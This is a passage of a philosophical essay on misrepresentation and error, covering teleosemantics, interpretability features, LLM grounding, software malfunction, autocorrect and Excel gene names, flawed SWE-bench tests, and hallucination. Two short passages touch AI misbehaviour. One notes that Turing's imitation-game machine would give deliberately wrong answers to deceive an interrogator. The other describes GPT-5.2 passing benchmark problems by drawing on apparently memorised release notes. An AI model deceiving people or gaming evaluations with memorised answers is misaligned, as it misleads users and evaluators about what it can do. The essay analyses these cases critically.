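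Papineau, in *Teleosemantics* (2016), treats monkeys' alarm calls similarly. Monkeys run into the trees at one call, look up at a second and look down at a third. He holds that each call is true when the response it prompts would help the hearers survive, so the three calls are true when there is a leopard, an eagle or a snake, respectively.

In the frog, the consumer is the system that controls the tongue, and its job is to get food. It could do that job only when food was there, so the state represents frog food and is false when a pellet triggers it. The same reasoning suggests that the bacterium's magnets represent the direction of oxygen-free water.

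Karen Neander thinks the frog doesn't misrepresent the pellet. On her theory, a perceptual state represents what selection favoured the system for responding to. A frog's visual system doesn't respond to how nutritious a thing is, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. So the state represents something small, dark and moving, and the pellet is all of these. The visual system also responds to the light that reaches the frog's eye, but Neander argues that the state doesn't represent the light, because selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the thing, and not the other way round. Her theory is about perception, but if we extended it to bacteria, it would probably imply that they represent the earth's magnetic north, which they detect by means of the local field.

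Frogs can still misrepresent on this theory. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs, which are not small, dark, moving things. But a healthy frog that swallows a pellet has represented it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food.

Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to argue against Millikan. In some colour-blind kimu, a mutation makes red things cause a brain state that the kimu enjoy. These kimu climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, and so they avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski thinks the kimu are just looking for something red, since they would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag.

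Millikan accepts what her theory implies about the kimu, and replies that a state need not represent what causes it. A tortoise can represent something as food even though nobody can see nutritional value. Her reply is reasonable for states that guide eating, but Neander's account seems better for vision. A scientist studying what a frog can distinguish by sight would find no error to explain when the frog snaps at the pellet. The snap would still be a mistake, because it doesn't feed the frog, but it would be a normative error in what the frog did, like the hen's, and not the result of a false state.

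### How falsehood depends on function

On all these theories, even representational error, as distinct from normative error, depends on a norm of function. A teleosemanticist can agree with anti-normativists that once a state has content, we need only look at the world to see whether the state is false. But the state has that content only because it, or a system that makes or uses it, has a function.

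According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleosemanticists take the norms of function to be descriptive, as Garson does. Such norms would not satisfy someone who thinks that meaning determines what a speaker ought to say. But they offer an answer to what could give a belief its purpose if nobody designed it, a question that the comparison between beliefs and maps left open.

Misrepresentation also need not be malfunction. If Millikan is right, a perfectly healthy frog misrepresents the pellet.

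Tyler Burge objects that these theories find representation nearly everywhere. He thinks we should attribute it only where it helps explain something, and he thinks it doesn't for bacteria. We can explain the bacterium's death with magnets and oxygen. If Burge is right, none of the contents in the table is correct, and survival is the only standard by which the bacterium may have gone wrong. Some teleosemanticists accept that very simple organisms represent things. Peter Schulte instead holds that representation requires a mechanism that keeps track of something, such as an object's size, while the signals from the object change.

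Mann (2021) discusses a related objection and quotes Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who hold that basic minds "target" objects without representing them. On their view, a frog's strike could miss its target even though the frog would have no representation that could be false.

Mendelovici (2012) raises a different problem in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*. There may be no colours, in which case our experiences of colour are always false in the same way. It is hard to see how a state that has never been accurate could get its content from past successes. Her objection doesn't affect the frog, whose ancestors did catch flies, but it suggests that teleosemantics might not account for every kind of error.

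### Cows at night

The disjunction problem also arises for artificial neural networks. Researchers in *interpretability*, who study what happens inside trained networks, look for *features*, patterns of internal activity that go with something recognisable, such as horses. They often find a feature by showing the network many inputs and noting which pattern appears when the inputs contain horses. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum dialogue between writers identified as John and Steve, argues that such methods repeat the philosophers' early mistake of explaining representation by correlation.

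Suppose a network for cleaning up blurred pictures receives a picture of a cow at night. The pattern that usually goes with horses appears, and the network produces a picture of a horse. The pattern could be a feature for horses that has occurred wrongly, or a feature for *horses or cows at night* that has occurred correctly. Correlations between the pattern and the pictures fit both descriptions. A researcher who sees the pattern appear for some cows may conclude that it represents a mixture of things, when the network may have a single feature for horses that is sometimes wrong.

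To misrepresent a cow as a horse, the feature must carry information about horses, and the rest of the network must use that information. Something must also make the feature represent horses, rather than whatever happens to activate it. The dialogue suggests that training could do this. If training shaped the feature to activate when horses are present, it can represent horses even though it sometimes activates without them. John recommends this as only one approach, and isn't sure it is the right one.

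A reader of the dialogue proposes that the feature is mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions, a test that doesn't mention functions. If the observer expects brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal confidence, "horse or cow at night" may be exactly what the feature means. If the observer confidently expects a horse and a torch reveals a cow, the observer was wrong. The reader adds that people can mistake stars for comets, even though such mistakes made no difference to their ancestors' survival.

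This test is a good way to find out what a feature means, because it covers both what activates the feature and what the feature leads to. But a prediction can be wrong only if it already has content, so the test doesn't explain where content comes from. We would compare the picture network's output with a sharp photograph of the cow, which is the right standard because training rewarded the network for restoring pictures. As for stars and comets, many teleosemanticists think that learning, like evolution, can create functions.

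### What training selects for

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, so it is harder to see how it could represent anything outside text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some states inside such models have functions directed at the world. They leave aside whether the models understand or believe anything. In their view, a model's immediate function is to predict tokens, but doing so may serve further functions, such as describing things accurately.

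Their main argument concerns the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. People compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to give more answers of the preferred kind. If the judges always prefer the more accurate answer, the adjustment will strengthen internal states that help the model answer accurately, so these states acquire the function of tracking the relevant facts. A state misrepresents those facts when it fails to track them.

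Their second argument is that learning to predict text can be enough in some limited domains. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so tracking the situation is more efficient for a model than memorising descriptions. The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict moves from transcripts of Othello games. Researchers found patterns inside it that corresponded to whether a square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the network's internal activity, it predicted moves that suited the altered board.

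This shows that the network uses the pattern, but it is less clear that the pattern represents a board. In Othello, the list of moves determines where every disc is, so *this disc is mine* and *the moves listed make this disc mine* are normally true together. If a scorekeeper writes down the wrong square, the pattern may fit the transcript but not the board. As with the bacterium's magnets, whether the pattern is then false depends on which of the two it represents.

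*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, rejects both arguments. It holds that learning to predict text produces states that represent which words occur together, and that further training redirects those states towards what people *believe*, as expressed in their writing and their ratings of answers, rather than towards the world.

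The two papers' accounts would differ on particular errors. Suppose most of the judges wrongly believe that bats are blind, and the model comes to write "Bats are blind" because they prefer answers that agree with them. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, a state that was supposed to track facts about bats may have misrepresented those facts. If the workshop paper is right, the state may correctly represent what people think, and only the sentence is false.

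Here the workshop paper seems to have the better argument. When the judges are wrong, training strengthens the answer they prefer instead of the true one. Coelho Mollo and Millière could borrow Neander's point and reply that the judges' opinions are only a means of selecting for truth, as light is only a means by which frogs respond to flies. But responding to light helps a frog only if it catches food, whereas a judge's preference is enough to strengthen an answer. To claim that truth is the goal, we have to appeal to the developers' purpose in using the judges, and not to selection alone. The objection wouldn't apply if developers rewarded a model for writing programs that pass a test, because nobody's opinion of the program would affect the reward. So features in the same model might differ in what they represent.

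Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects more generally that language models borrow their connection with the world from the people who rate their answers. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets goes hungry, but nothing similar happens to a model. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people know about enriched uranium only from others, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. This answers the charge that a second-hand connection doesn't count, but it doesn't show whether training has given a model's states the function of tracking uranium or only of tracking what people write about it.

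If misrepresentation depends on a system's history, researchers can't identify errors inside a network without knowing how it was trained. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting values happen to exactly match those of a trained one. The untrained model would give the same answers, but on their view its states would have no functions, so they couldn't misrepresent anything.

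### Warsaw or Kraków

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers another way for a state to have content. A map represents a city partly because its marks are arranged like the city's streets, and states in a network might similarly match relations in the world. Abdou and colleagues, for example, found that in some language models the states produced by colour words are arranged, to a modest degree, like the colours themselves.

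Such matches are easy to find and may be coincidental. Distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore requires the system to *exploit* the match. The relations between its states must affect what it does, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the thing represented.

Some evidence suggests that the first condition holds. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that some models turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a certain pattern to their internal activity. Adding the same pattern could also turn "China" into "Beijing", although it had no effect in 37% of cases.

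The second condition requires us to know what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard, and a model still answers "Warsaw". The answer is wrong if the model's task is to name capitals, but right if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses the model's training to decide which task it has. Training to predict text rewards probable words, true or not, while training on people's judgements of honesty and helpfulness can penalise false answers. So his account changes what carries the content but still relies on a norm of function to determine success.

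Williams allows that a model trained only to predict text might still represent the real capitals, as a step towards predicting what people will write. To test this, he proposes altering the arrangement of a model's states, sometimes to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and sometimes to match the words that most often occur together. These can differ, since people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. If matching the real capitals improved the model's performance more, that would be evidence that it relies on a representation of them. A state that paired Australia with Sydney could then misrepresent Australia, whereas the same state might be accurate in a model that relies only on word patterns.

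Chen and colleagues came close to this experiment in 2023. They changed two models' internal states for the names of cities so that the states fitted the cities' real locations less well, and the models became worse at saying which country each city was in. But both models had learned only to predict text, and the researchers scored their answers against real geography instead of against what people would probably write. They also didn't test what happened when they changed how well the states matched patterns of word use. So the states may have represented where the cities are, or only how people write about them.

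## Autocorrect and other programs: an error by which standard?

It is hard to tell what the states inside a language model represent, partly because nobody wrote them. Programmers write most other programs line by line, and they often record what each program is supposed to do. Even so, people disagree about whether such a program has made a mistake, often because they are judging it by different standards.

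### Turing's two kinds of error

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought that critics who claimed machines can't make mistakes were confusing two kinds of mistake. An *error of functioning* occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An *error of conclusion* occurs when a machine types something false, which is possible only if people attach a meaning to what it types.

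The abstract machines that philosophers discuss are mathematical fictions with no parts that could break. Turing agreed that these never make errors of functioning. But a machine in perfect working order can still make errors of conclusion. Turing suggested that it might do nothing but type "0 = 1" repeatedly.

In Turing's more realistic example, a machine draws conclusions by scientific induction, a method he thought we must expect to give false results occasionally. Suppose a machine has recorded a thousand punctual trains and predicts that the next one will be punctual too. If that train is late, the prediction was false, but nothing in the machine needs repair. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) describes errors of conclusion as failures in a program's design. That doesn't fit Turing's example, because even a well-designed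 method of induction will lead to some false conclusions.

A wrong answer can be the one the designers wanted. In Turing's *imitation game*, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Always getting sums right would expose the machine, so Turing said that a machine programmed for the game would give some wrong answers, chosen to confuse the interrogator. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks a player to add 34957 to 70764, and after about thirty seconds the player answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the discrepancy, but a machine that gave this answer would be playing the game well despite getting the sum wrong.

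Whether a wrong output is evidence of a breakdown depends on what the design allows. In *AI and all that*, Downes recalls handing out cheap calculators for exams in a probability class. They often broke, and the students could tell because the sums came out wrong, so those calculators went in the bin. That was sensible, because a working calculator doesn't get simple sums wrong. But one wrong word from autocorrect is no reason to throw away a phone. Autocorrect works by guessing, and some of its guesses will be wrong even when nothing is broken.

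### Fault, error and failure

A *specification* is a statement of what a program has to do. Engineers who study reliability divide up a breakdown more finely than Turing did. They call a defect, such as a wrong line of code, a *fault*. A fault may put the running system into an incorrect internal state, called an *error*. If that state makes the system deliver the wrong thing to its users, the result is a *failure*.

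Suppose a cinema's specification gives the child price to anyone aged fifteen or under, but the programmer writes "under fifteen". The incorrect condition in the code is a fault. When a fifteen-year-old books a seat, the program classes her as an adult (an error) and charges her £12 instead of £8 (a failure). If everybody pays £5 on Tuesdays, the same error causes no failure that day. If no fifteen-year-old ever books, the fault has no effect.

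The specification may be wrong too. If the manager meant to write "sixteen or under", a program that follows her specification exactly will overcharge sixteen-year-olds. A programmer who checks the code only against the specification will find nothing to correct, even though the program doesn't do what the manager wanted.

Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero use the word *miscomputation* for errors in computing systems, and classify them by how and where they arise. Buda and colleagues summarise their four types:

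- *Mistakes* are conceptual errors, as when a designer misunderstands what the client wants.
- *Failures* are errors in working out a plan, as when somebody words a requirement wrongly or turns a good design into a poor algorithm. (Engineers use the word differently.)
- *Slips* are errors in the grammar or meaning of the code, most of which programming tools now catch.
- *Operational malfunctions* are hardware breakdowns while the program is running.

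Only operational malfunctions start in the machine. In the other cases, somebody made an error before the program ran, and the machine carries out instructions that contain it.

### Thirteen for six times seven

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, conclude that no copy of a program can malfunction. They begin with physical artefacts. An artefact *dysfunctions* if it is less reliable or less effective than one can justifiably expect of things of its type. For example, a starter motor with a few missing teeth will sometimes fail to start the car when a normal motor would. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if other guns of its type miss just as often.

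Copies of a program don't differ in this way, because they all contain the same instructions. If one copy goes wrong and another doesn't, Floridi and colleagues blame the hardware, and if every copy goes wrong, they blame the design. Suppose somebody meant to write a program that multiplies two whole numbers but accidentally wrote one that adds them. A user who enters 6 and 7 gets 13. They think that, strictly speaking, we should judge each copy as an adding program that works, and attribute the error only to the designer.

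They are right about the repair. Reinstalling the program wouldn't help, because the new copy would also give 13. Somebody has to rewrite it. The kettle whose designer specified the wrong switch was like this. But it is odd to judge the copy by a function nobody wanted it to have. Floridi and colleagues don't do this with a type of ballpoint pen that writes very poorly on most paper. They deny that such a pen is dysfunctional, but are also reluctant to say that it functions properly, because it can't achieve its goal. A program that adds can't achieve the goal of multiplying either. Whoever is to blame, 13 is the wrong answer, because the designer and the user both wanted 42.

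De Haas and Houkes (2025) reply in *Can't Software Malfunction?* that the conclusion rests on two false assumptions: that a program is a self-contained unit, and that engineers use it to control a machine's behaviour completely. Programs have become too complex for any technique to find every fault, and many people now help create and run them. So performance can vary, often for the worse, without a hardware failure or a design error.

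Keyboards that learn from their users seem to support this reply. Suppose two phones start with identical copies of a keyboard, and a toddler spends an afternoon hitting the keys on one. That copy may now correct its owner's messages worse than the other, although no hardware has broken. Floridi and colleagues could answer that the words a keyboard has learned are data, not part of the program, or that a better design would have ignored the toddler. But people rely on the program and its data together, and designers can hardly foresee everything that might happen to a phone.

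Buda and colleagues object that de Haas and Houkes only move the responsibility from some engineers to others. In December 2007, an update to the online game EVE Online used a file called boot.ini, which shared its name with a file Windows needed to start. The Windows file was deleted, and several thousand computers failed to start. Floridi and colleagues trace this to the game's engineers. According to Buda and colleagues, de Haas and Houkes end up blaming the engineers of Windows for allowing the deletion. They disagree about who should have prevented the failure, but nobody disputes that it was a failure, because the players all wanted their computers to start.

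Floridi and colleagues allow that a type of software can *misfunction*, at least in a loose sense. Something misfunctions if it does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect. For example, a camera that takes good pictures but overheats is misfunctioning, because other cameras take pictures without overheating. They don't count a petrol car's pollution as a misfunction, because burning petrol always pollutes, but they add that people may come to see it as one once clean vehicles are widely available at a similar cost.

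### Why "Nyah" becomes "nah"

Autocorrect programs of the traditional kind make an induction from how people write. When somebody types a string of letters, the program lists the words she might have meant, including the string itself if it is a known word or name. It then gives each of them a score:

- score = how common the word is × how likely a person who means that word is to type this string

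The first of these numbers is the word's *prior*. Dividing a word's score by the sum of all the scores gives the probability that the writer meant that word.

Suppose a woman types "Nyah", the name of a friend, and the program considers only that name and the word "nah". All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Word she may have meant | Prior | Chance of typing "Nyah" | Score | Probability |
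|---|---|---|---|---|
| nah | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.00000001 | about 91% |
| Nyah | 0.000000001 | 0.95 | 0.00000000095 | about 9% |

People rarely mistype "nah" as "Nyah", but "nah" is ten thousand times as common as the name, so most instances of "Nyah" are typos. In a hundred billion words, people would mean "nah" a million times and mistype it as "Nyah" a thousand times. They would mean the name a hundred times and type it correctly 95 times. A program that changes every "Nyah" to "nah" would therefore be right 1,000 times and wrong 95 times, which makes the change the better bet even though it is wrong for this writer.

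### One change and five standards

Whether the program made a mistake depends on the standard:

| Standard | Is the change to "nah" correct? |
|---|---|
| The rule in the code | Yes, because "nah" has the higher score |
| Accuracy in the long run | Yes, as a policy for all writers |
| The dictionary | Yes, if it lists "nah" but not "Nyah" |
| What the writer intended | No |
| What is in the writer's interests | No, if she wants her friend to get a message with her name in it |

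A program can break the rule in its specification and still produce the word the writer wanted. Suppose the programmer had accidentally written a plus sign instead of the multiplication sign, as in the example from Floridi and colleagues. The score would then be about 0.001 for "nah" and about 0.95 for the name, so the keyboard would leave "Nyah" alone. This writer would have no complaint, but the program would also leave "Nyah" alone the thousand times that people meant "nah", and an engineer would be right to call it faulty.

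Accuracy in the long run depends on whose typing one counts. If the figures for "nah" stay the same, the name scores higher once it makes up more than about one word in 95 million. Someone who types two thousand words a day would need 130 years to type that many, so if this writer uses the name even once in her life, it is common enough in her own writing to score higher. The change was the better choice only for a program that had no information about who was typing.

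For names, the dictionary is the weakest of the five standards. "Nyah" is the correct spelling because that is how her friend spells it, whether or not any dictionary includes it. When Microsoft added Welsh names to its dictionaries, it was updating them to match the names people have.

What a writer intends to type usually serves his interests, but not always. Suppose a man deliberately types "Cathrine" in a job application because he thinks that is how the manager spells her name. If the keyboard changes it to the correct "Catherine", it replaces the spelling he intended with one that serves him better.

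A standard based on interests also depends on how much each kind of error matters. A friend who reads "nyah, too tired" will understand it, but one who reads "Happy birthday, nah" may be hurt. In the invented example, the keyboard makes about ten and a half correct changes for every wrong one. If a wrong change is more than ten and a half times as bad as an uncorrected slip, the keyboard should leave "Nyah" alone, even though "nah" is still the more probable word. The makers could achieve this by setting the keyboard to change a word only when the alternative is at least 95% probable.

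An average also doesn't show who is affected by the errors. The 95 wrong changes all affect people who are named Nyah or who write to someone who is, while the 1,000 correct ones are spread across everyone who mistypes "nah". People named Nyah therefore have reason to complain about the policy as well as about particular messages.

I think the writer's intention is the right standard for a single change, because people use autocorrect to write what they mean. The coded rule and its accuracy matter because they help people do that. An engineer can then say that the program made a good guess, while the writer says that it got the word wrong. The idea of misfunction is useful for the further question of whether the policy is good. Any keyboard that corrects typing errors will make some wrong guesses, just as any petrol car pollutes. But a keyboard could avoid many of them with a longer list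 of names, so changing names that are easy to list is more like the overheating camera.

### Are the stored frequencies ever false?

The change from "Nyah" to "nah" is a normative error if the standard is what the writer intended. It may also result from a representational error, if something in the program is false, most obviously one of the stored word frequencies. The figure 0.00001 for "nah" could be a record that people write "nah" once in every 100,000 words, which would be inaccurate if they wrote it more often. Or the figure could be just a setting that engineers adjust until the keyboard works well.

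How engineers would correct autocorrect's figure for a word's frequency gives some indication of whether it is a record of how people write or a setting chosen to make the program work well. A figure for "nah" taken from newspaper articles, where the word is rare, may be accurate for newspapers but a poor guide to text messages. If engineers replace it with a count from messages, they are treating it as a record of how people write messages. But they also commonly give a small frequency to words that never appeared in the count, because the program could never choose a word with a frequency of zero. A company might even make the figure for a rare name a hundred times too high so that the keyboard stops replacing it. Nobody at the company would regard that as an inaccuracy to correct, because the figure that began as a record is now a setting.

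There is a reasonable case for treating the ordinary figures as representations. Engineers include them to show how often people use each word, and the program generally guesses better when the figures are accurate. This would satisfy someone like Millikan, who looks at how a system uses a state to decide whether it represents something. The figures can represent word use without the program believing anything, just as a timetable can represent departure times without having beliefs.

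But the keyboard can make a mistake even if its frequencies are exactly right, as when it replaces the name in the invented example. The 91% figure isn't false because this writer was one of the other 9%, just as one dry afternoon doesn't refute a forecast of a 91% chance of rain.

The program must also store the winning word somewhere before it changes the message. A programmer could label that place in memory "intended word" or "highest score", and the program would run the same way. What is stored there is false if it means that the writer intended "nah", but true if it means only that "nah" had the highest score. The bacterium's magnets presented a similar choice, though here we can ask the programmer. Whatever she answers, the message has the wrong word in it, so we can call this a mistake without finding a false state inside the phone.

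Autocorrect can also affect the writing it is supposed to follow. Miler (2023), in *Error-free writing, at leasg most of the timr*, calls it "a normative force", but one that people's unpredictable use of language always overwhelms. Suppose a company updates its word frequencies by counting words in the messages people send. Whenever the keyboard replaces "Nyah" with "nah" and the writer doesn't notice, the next count will include one fewer "Nyah" and one more "nah". The count will be accurate, but partly because the keyboard changed the messages being counted.

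### Keyboards without a list of frequencies

Many newer keyboards use a neural network to estimate how probable each word is. Apple, for example, introduced a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, for autocorrect in its 2023 iPhone software. A transformer takes the surrounding words into account, so it may rate the name as more probable after "Happy birthday" and "nah" as more probable after "Are you coming out?" The keyboard still has to combine these probabilities with how likely a person is to hit those keys when she means each word.

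But no entry in the network holds the frequency of "Nyah", so an engineer can't look up the number and correct it. The network computes the name's probability from a very large number of internal values, which also affect the probabilities of other words. The engineer can train the network on more text that contains the name, or give the keyboard a separate list of words to leave alone. This makes it harder to say what, if anything, in the network is an inaccurate record of how people write.

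Buda and colleagues argue that a trained model has no functional specification of its own, because what it does emerges from the examples in its training. They describe three ways in which such a system can go wrong:

- An *error of design* lies in the training examples or in the settings for training, such as a collection of messages that leaves out most African names.
- An *error of prediction* is a mismatch between the output and the truth, such as "nah" where the writer meant "Nyah".
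- An *error of justification* is an output that may be correct but has the wrong basis.

Their example of an error of justification is a program that learned to tell wolves from dogs by the background, because the wolves in its training pictures often stood in snow. Similarly, a keyboard might leave "Nyah" alone only because training had made it less likely to change capitalized words at the start of a sentence. The writer would get the word she wanted, but she would be unwise to rely on the keyboard to keep it in the middle of a sentence.

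Some prediction errors are unavoidable. Two people can type the same message and mean different words by the same four letters, so a program that has only the message can't be right about both. Buda and colleagues call the error that remains even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities the *Bayes error*. In the invented example, it is the 95 wrong changes out of 1,095. Turing's point about induction therefore applies to neural keyboards too. More information about the writer would reduce the error, but better calculation alone would not remove it.

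The trained model still has a standard, even though it has no specification. The company and its users both want the keyboard to produce the words that users mean. Engineers have only lost a convenient way to find out where a mistake came from, which was to compare the code with a written statement of what it should do.

### Genes that became dates

Microsoft Excel turns entries that look like dates into dates. If somebody types "mar 1" in a column of appointments, this saves time. But biologists use Excel for lists of genes, and two human genes used to be called MARCH1 and SEPT2. Excel turned these names into 1-Mar and 2-Sep. Because it stores a date as a count of days, changing the cell's format to text afterwards gave a five-digit number instead of the gene's name.

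In 2016 Mark Ziemann, Yotam Eren and Assam El-Osta published a survey of the spreadsheets that accompany papers in 18 scientific journals. About a fifth of the papers with gene lists in Excel files had errors of this kind. In 2021 Ziemann and other colleagues published a larger survey, of more than 11,000 articles, and found errors in about 31%. Five years of publicity hadn't solved the problem, but the higher rate doesn't show that biologists had become less careful, because the later survey covered many more journals.

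Excel was following its rule when it made these changes, and the rule was probably helpful for most people. No hardware had failed, and every copy of the program with the same settings would have done the same. The changes were still wrong by the standard of what the biologists intended. They also led to representational errors, because a table meant to list the genes active in a tumour misreports those genes if it includes "1-Mar".

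Buda and colleagues discuss a view on which such cases are not miscomputations. On this view, users' purposes help determine what counts as correct, and a program's specification can change in response to them. They describe Tatsuo Horiuchi, a Japanese pensioner who used Excel's drawing tools to make elaborate paintings. The designers had neither planned for this use nor excluded it, and they later improved the tools and promoted the practice. Under Buda and colleagues' definition, a program miscomputes only when it allows a use that its specification explicitly forbids.

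This definition fits Horiuchi and a virus that exploits a program's features. But it is about what a program lets people do, so it doesn't cover the biologists' complaint about what Excel did to their work. Microsoft never forbade lists of genes, so by this definition Excel didn't miscompute when it spoiled them.

In 2020 the committee that approves human gene names announced replacements for those that Excel turned into dates, so MARCH1 became MARCHF1 and SEPT2 became SEPTIN2. In 2023 Microsoft added a setting that lets users turn off the conversion, which is on by default.

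Renaming the genes removed the error, but it doesn't follow that the old names were mistaken. A committee could rename a few dozen genes more easily than it could persuade every biologist to format a column correctly, or Microsoft to change a program that hundreds of millions of people use. Asking which change would remove an error therefore doesn't always reveal what was wrong, because sometimes the people who make the change are just the ones who can. Renaming the genes also didn't correct the papers already in print, whose tables still list dates among the genes.

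### Tests that reject correct programs

Programmers often check a program by writing another program to test it. The test then serves as the standard, but it can be wrong too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a large-scale case. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies had widely used to compare their language models. Each is a problem that programmers on a real software project have already fixed. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests. The fix must pass one group of tests that checks whether it solves the problem and another that checks whether it has broken anything else.

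In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, which its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description, which made the problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too *narrow*, because they required details of one particular solution. In 18.8% they were too *wide*, because they checked for things that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

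One of the narrow tests concerns a program that draws diagrams of other programs. Users wanted the diagrams to include some data-type information that the program was ignoring. The project's programmers solved this partly by writing a new function called "get_annotation", and their tests load that function by name, but the description doesn't mention the name. A model could therefore make the program draw the diagrams users wanted and still fail the tests because it gave its function a different name.

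An example of a wide test comes from an algebra program. Its programmers fixed three problems in the same function at once, and their tests check all three. The description in SWE-bench Verified covers only one, a missing solution to one type of equation. Models often fixed that problem but failed the tests because they hadn't fixed the other two.

Anscombe's shopper could also have a faulty list. If his wife wrote "butter" when she wanted margarine, he follows the list by bringing butter, but she still has to correct the list. The flawed tests are like her list, because a model can fail them and still do what the description specified.

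The tests were probably adequate for their original purpose. The project's programmers wrote them to check their own fix, so loading a function by the name they had just given it did no harm. The tests became faulty, without any change to their code, when other people used them to judge fixes by someone who had seen only the description.

A pass can also be misleading. GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had been added in about version 4.1 of the software, which suggests it had learned this from published notes on that version. Its code met the standard partly because of what it had seen in training, so the pass is poor evidence of how well it would solve a new problem.

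These percentages don't apply to the whole set. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model often failed them, and one would expect to find tests that reject correct fixes among such problems. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of all 500. The same choice makes the audit a poor way to find tests that accept incorrect fixes, since a model would tend to pass those. OpenAI also has an interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures, although it published the evidence about GPT-5.2 too, which counts against its own scores.

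Expert review had not prevented the flaws. In 2024 three experts had independently examined each of 1,699 problems to remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions, leaving the 500. The later reviewers could also be wrong, but in the case of the diagrams anyone can read the description and see that the name "get_annotation" isn't there.

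## Language models: false sentences, false beliefs and wrong dispositions

Engineers could show that a programming test was faulty by comparing it with the description of the problem. When a chatbot gets somebody's birthday wrong, the standard is clear, because a person has only one date of birth, but it is harder to say what has gone wrong.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

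Take the first answer by itself. There are at least four ways to describe it, and different evidence would favour each:

| Description | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| The sentence is false | Readers take the words in their ordinary sense, and the birth certificate has another date |
| The model has a false belief | It gives the same date however people ask, uses that date to work out his age or star sign, and drops it when someone shows it the certificate |
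| The model should have abstained | Its dates change from one attempt to the next, or it rates its own date as improbable, and it gives one anyway |
| The words say nothing | Words have meaning only if whatever produces them has certain intentions, and the model has none |

The first three descriptions could all be true together. The fourth rules out the first, because words that say nothing can't say anything false.

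### Words without a speaker

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend the fourth description. They argue that an output has a literal meaning only if its producer had the right kinds of intention, and that language models can't have such intentions. On this view, if a chatbot produces the sentence "He was born on 3 July", the sentence is neither true nor false.

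Hattiangadi and Schoubye use ambiguous words to support the first premise. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they assume she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though another interpretation was more natural for her listeners.

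They then extend the point to all words. Any string of letters could mean infinitely many things, and conventions differ between communities. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Toronto but may be about a car in London. A speaker therefore has to intend, though not necessarily consciously, to use one set of conventions. Sita has the required intention if a thought containing her concept of the flying mammal explains why she says "bat".

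They support the second premise by describing how language models process text. Software first divides the text into tokens, which often don't correspond to words, and gives each a number. "Bat" gets the same number in a sentence about caves as in one about cricket. The same type of network can also learn from proteins or brain scans, so they doubt that anything in the network represents the fact that its numbers stand for words. They think that if a model has any implicit beliefs, these are about which tokens tend to occur together.

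The point about "bat" is true only when text first enters the model. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that older systems gave a word like "bank" one fixed representation, whether the text was about rivers or money. A transformer replaces that representation with a new one that depends on the surrounding words. This removes one reason for thinking that nothing inside a model could distinguish the two meanings, though it doesn't prove that the model intends either one.

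Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings, and whose texts contain the same patterns of words as ours. A model trained on those texts would plausibly turn out exactly like one trained on ours and give the same outputs, so what the words mean would have made no difference to the model.

This is a good reason to think that a model's internal workings don't determine what its words mean. But something outside the model might, so the words could still have meaning. For example, the letters "gift" mean a present on an English label and poison on a German one, even if they are printed identically.

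### Borrowing a name

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen think the history of a word can give it a meaning. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so Lucy has said something false about Peano, even though she had never heard of him before and her only belief about him is wrong. She could talk about Peano because she picked up the name from people who used it for him. Language models also learn from text in which names have such a history.

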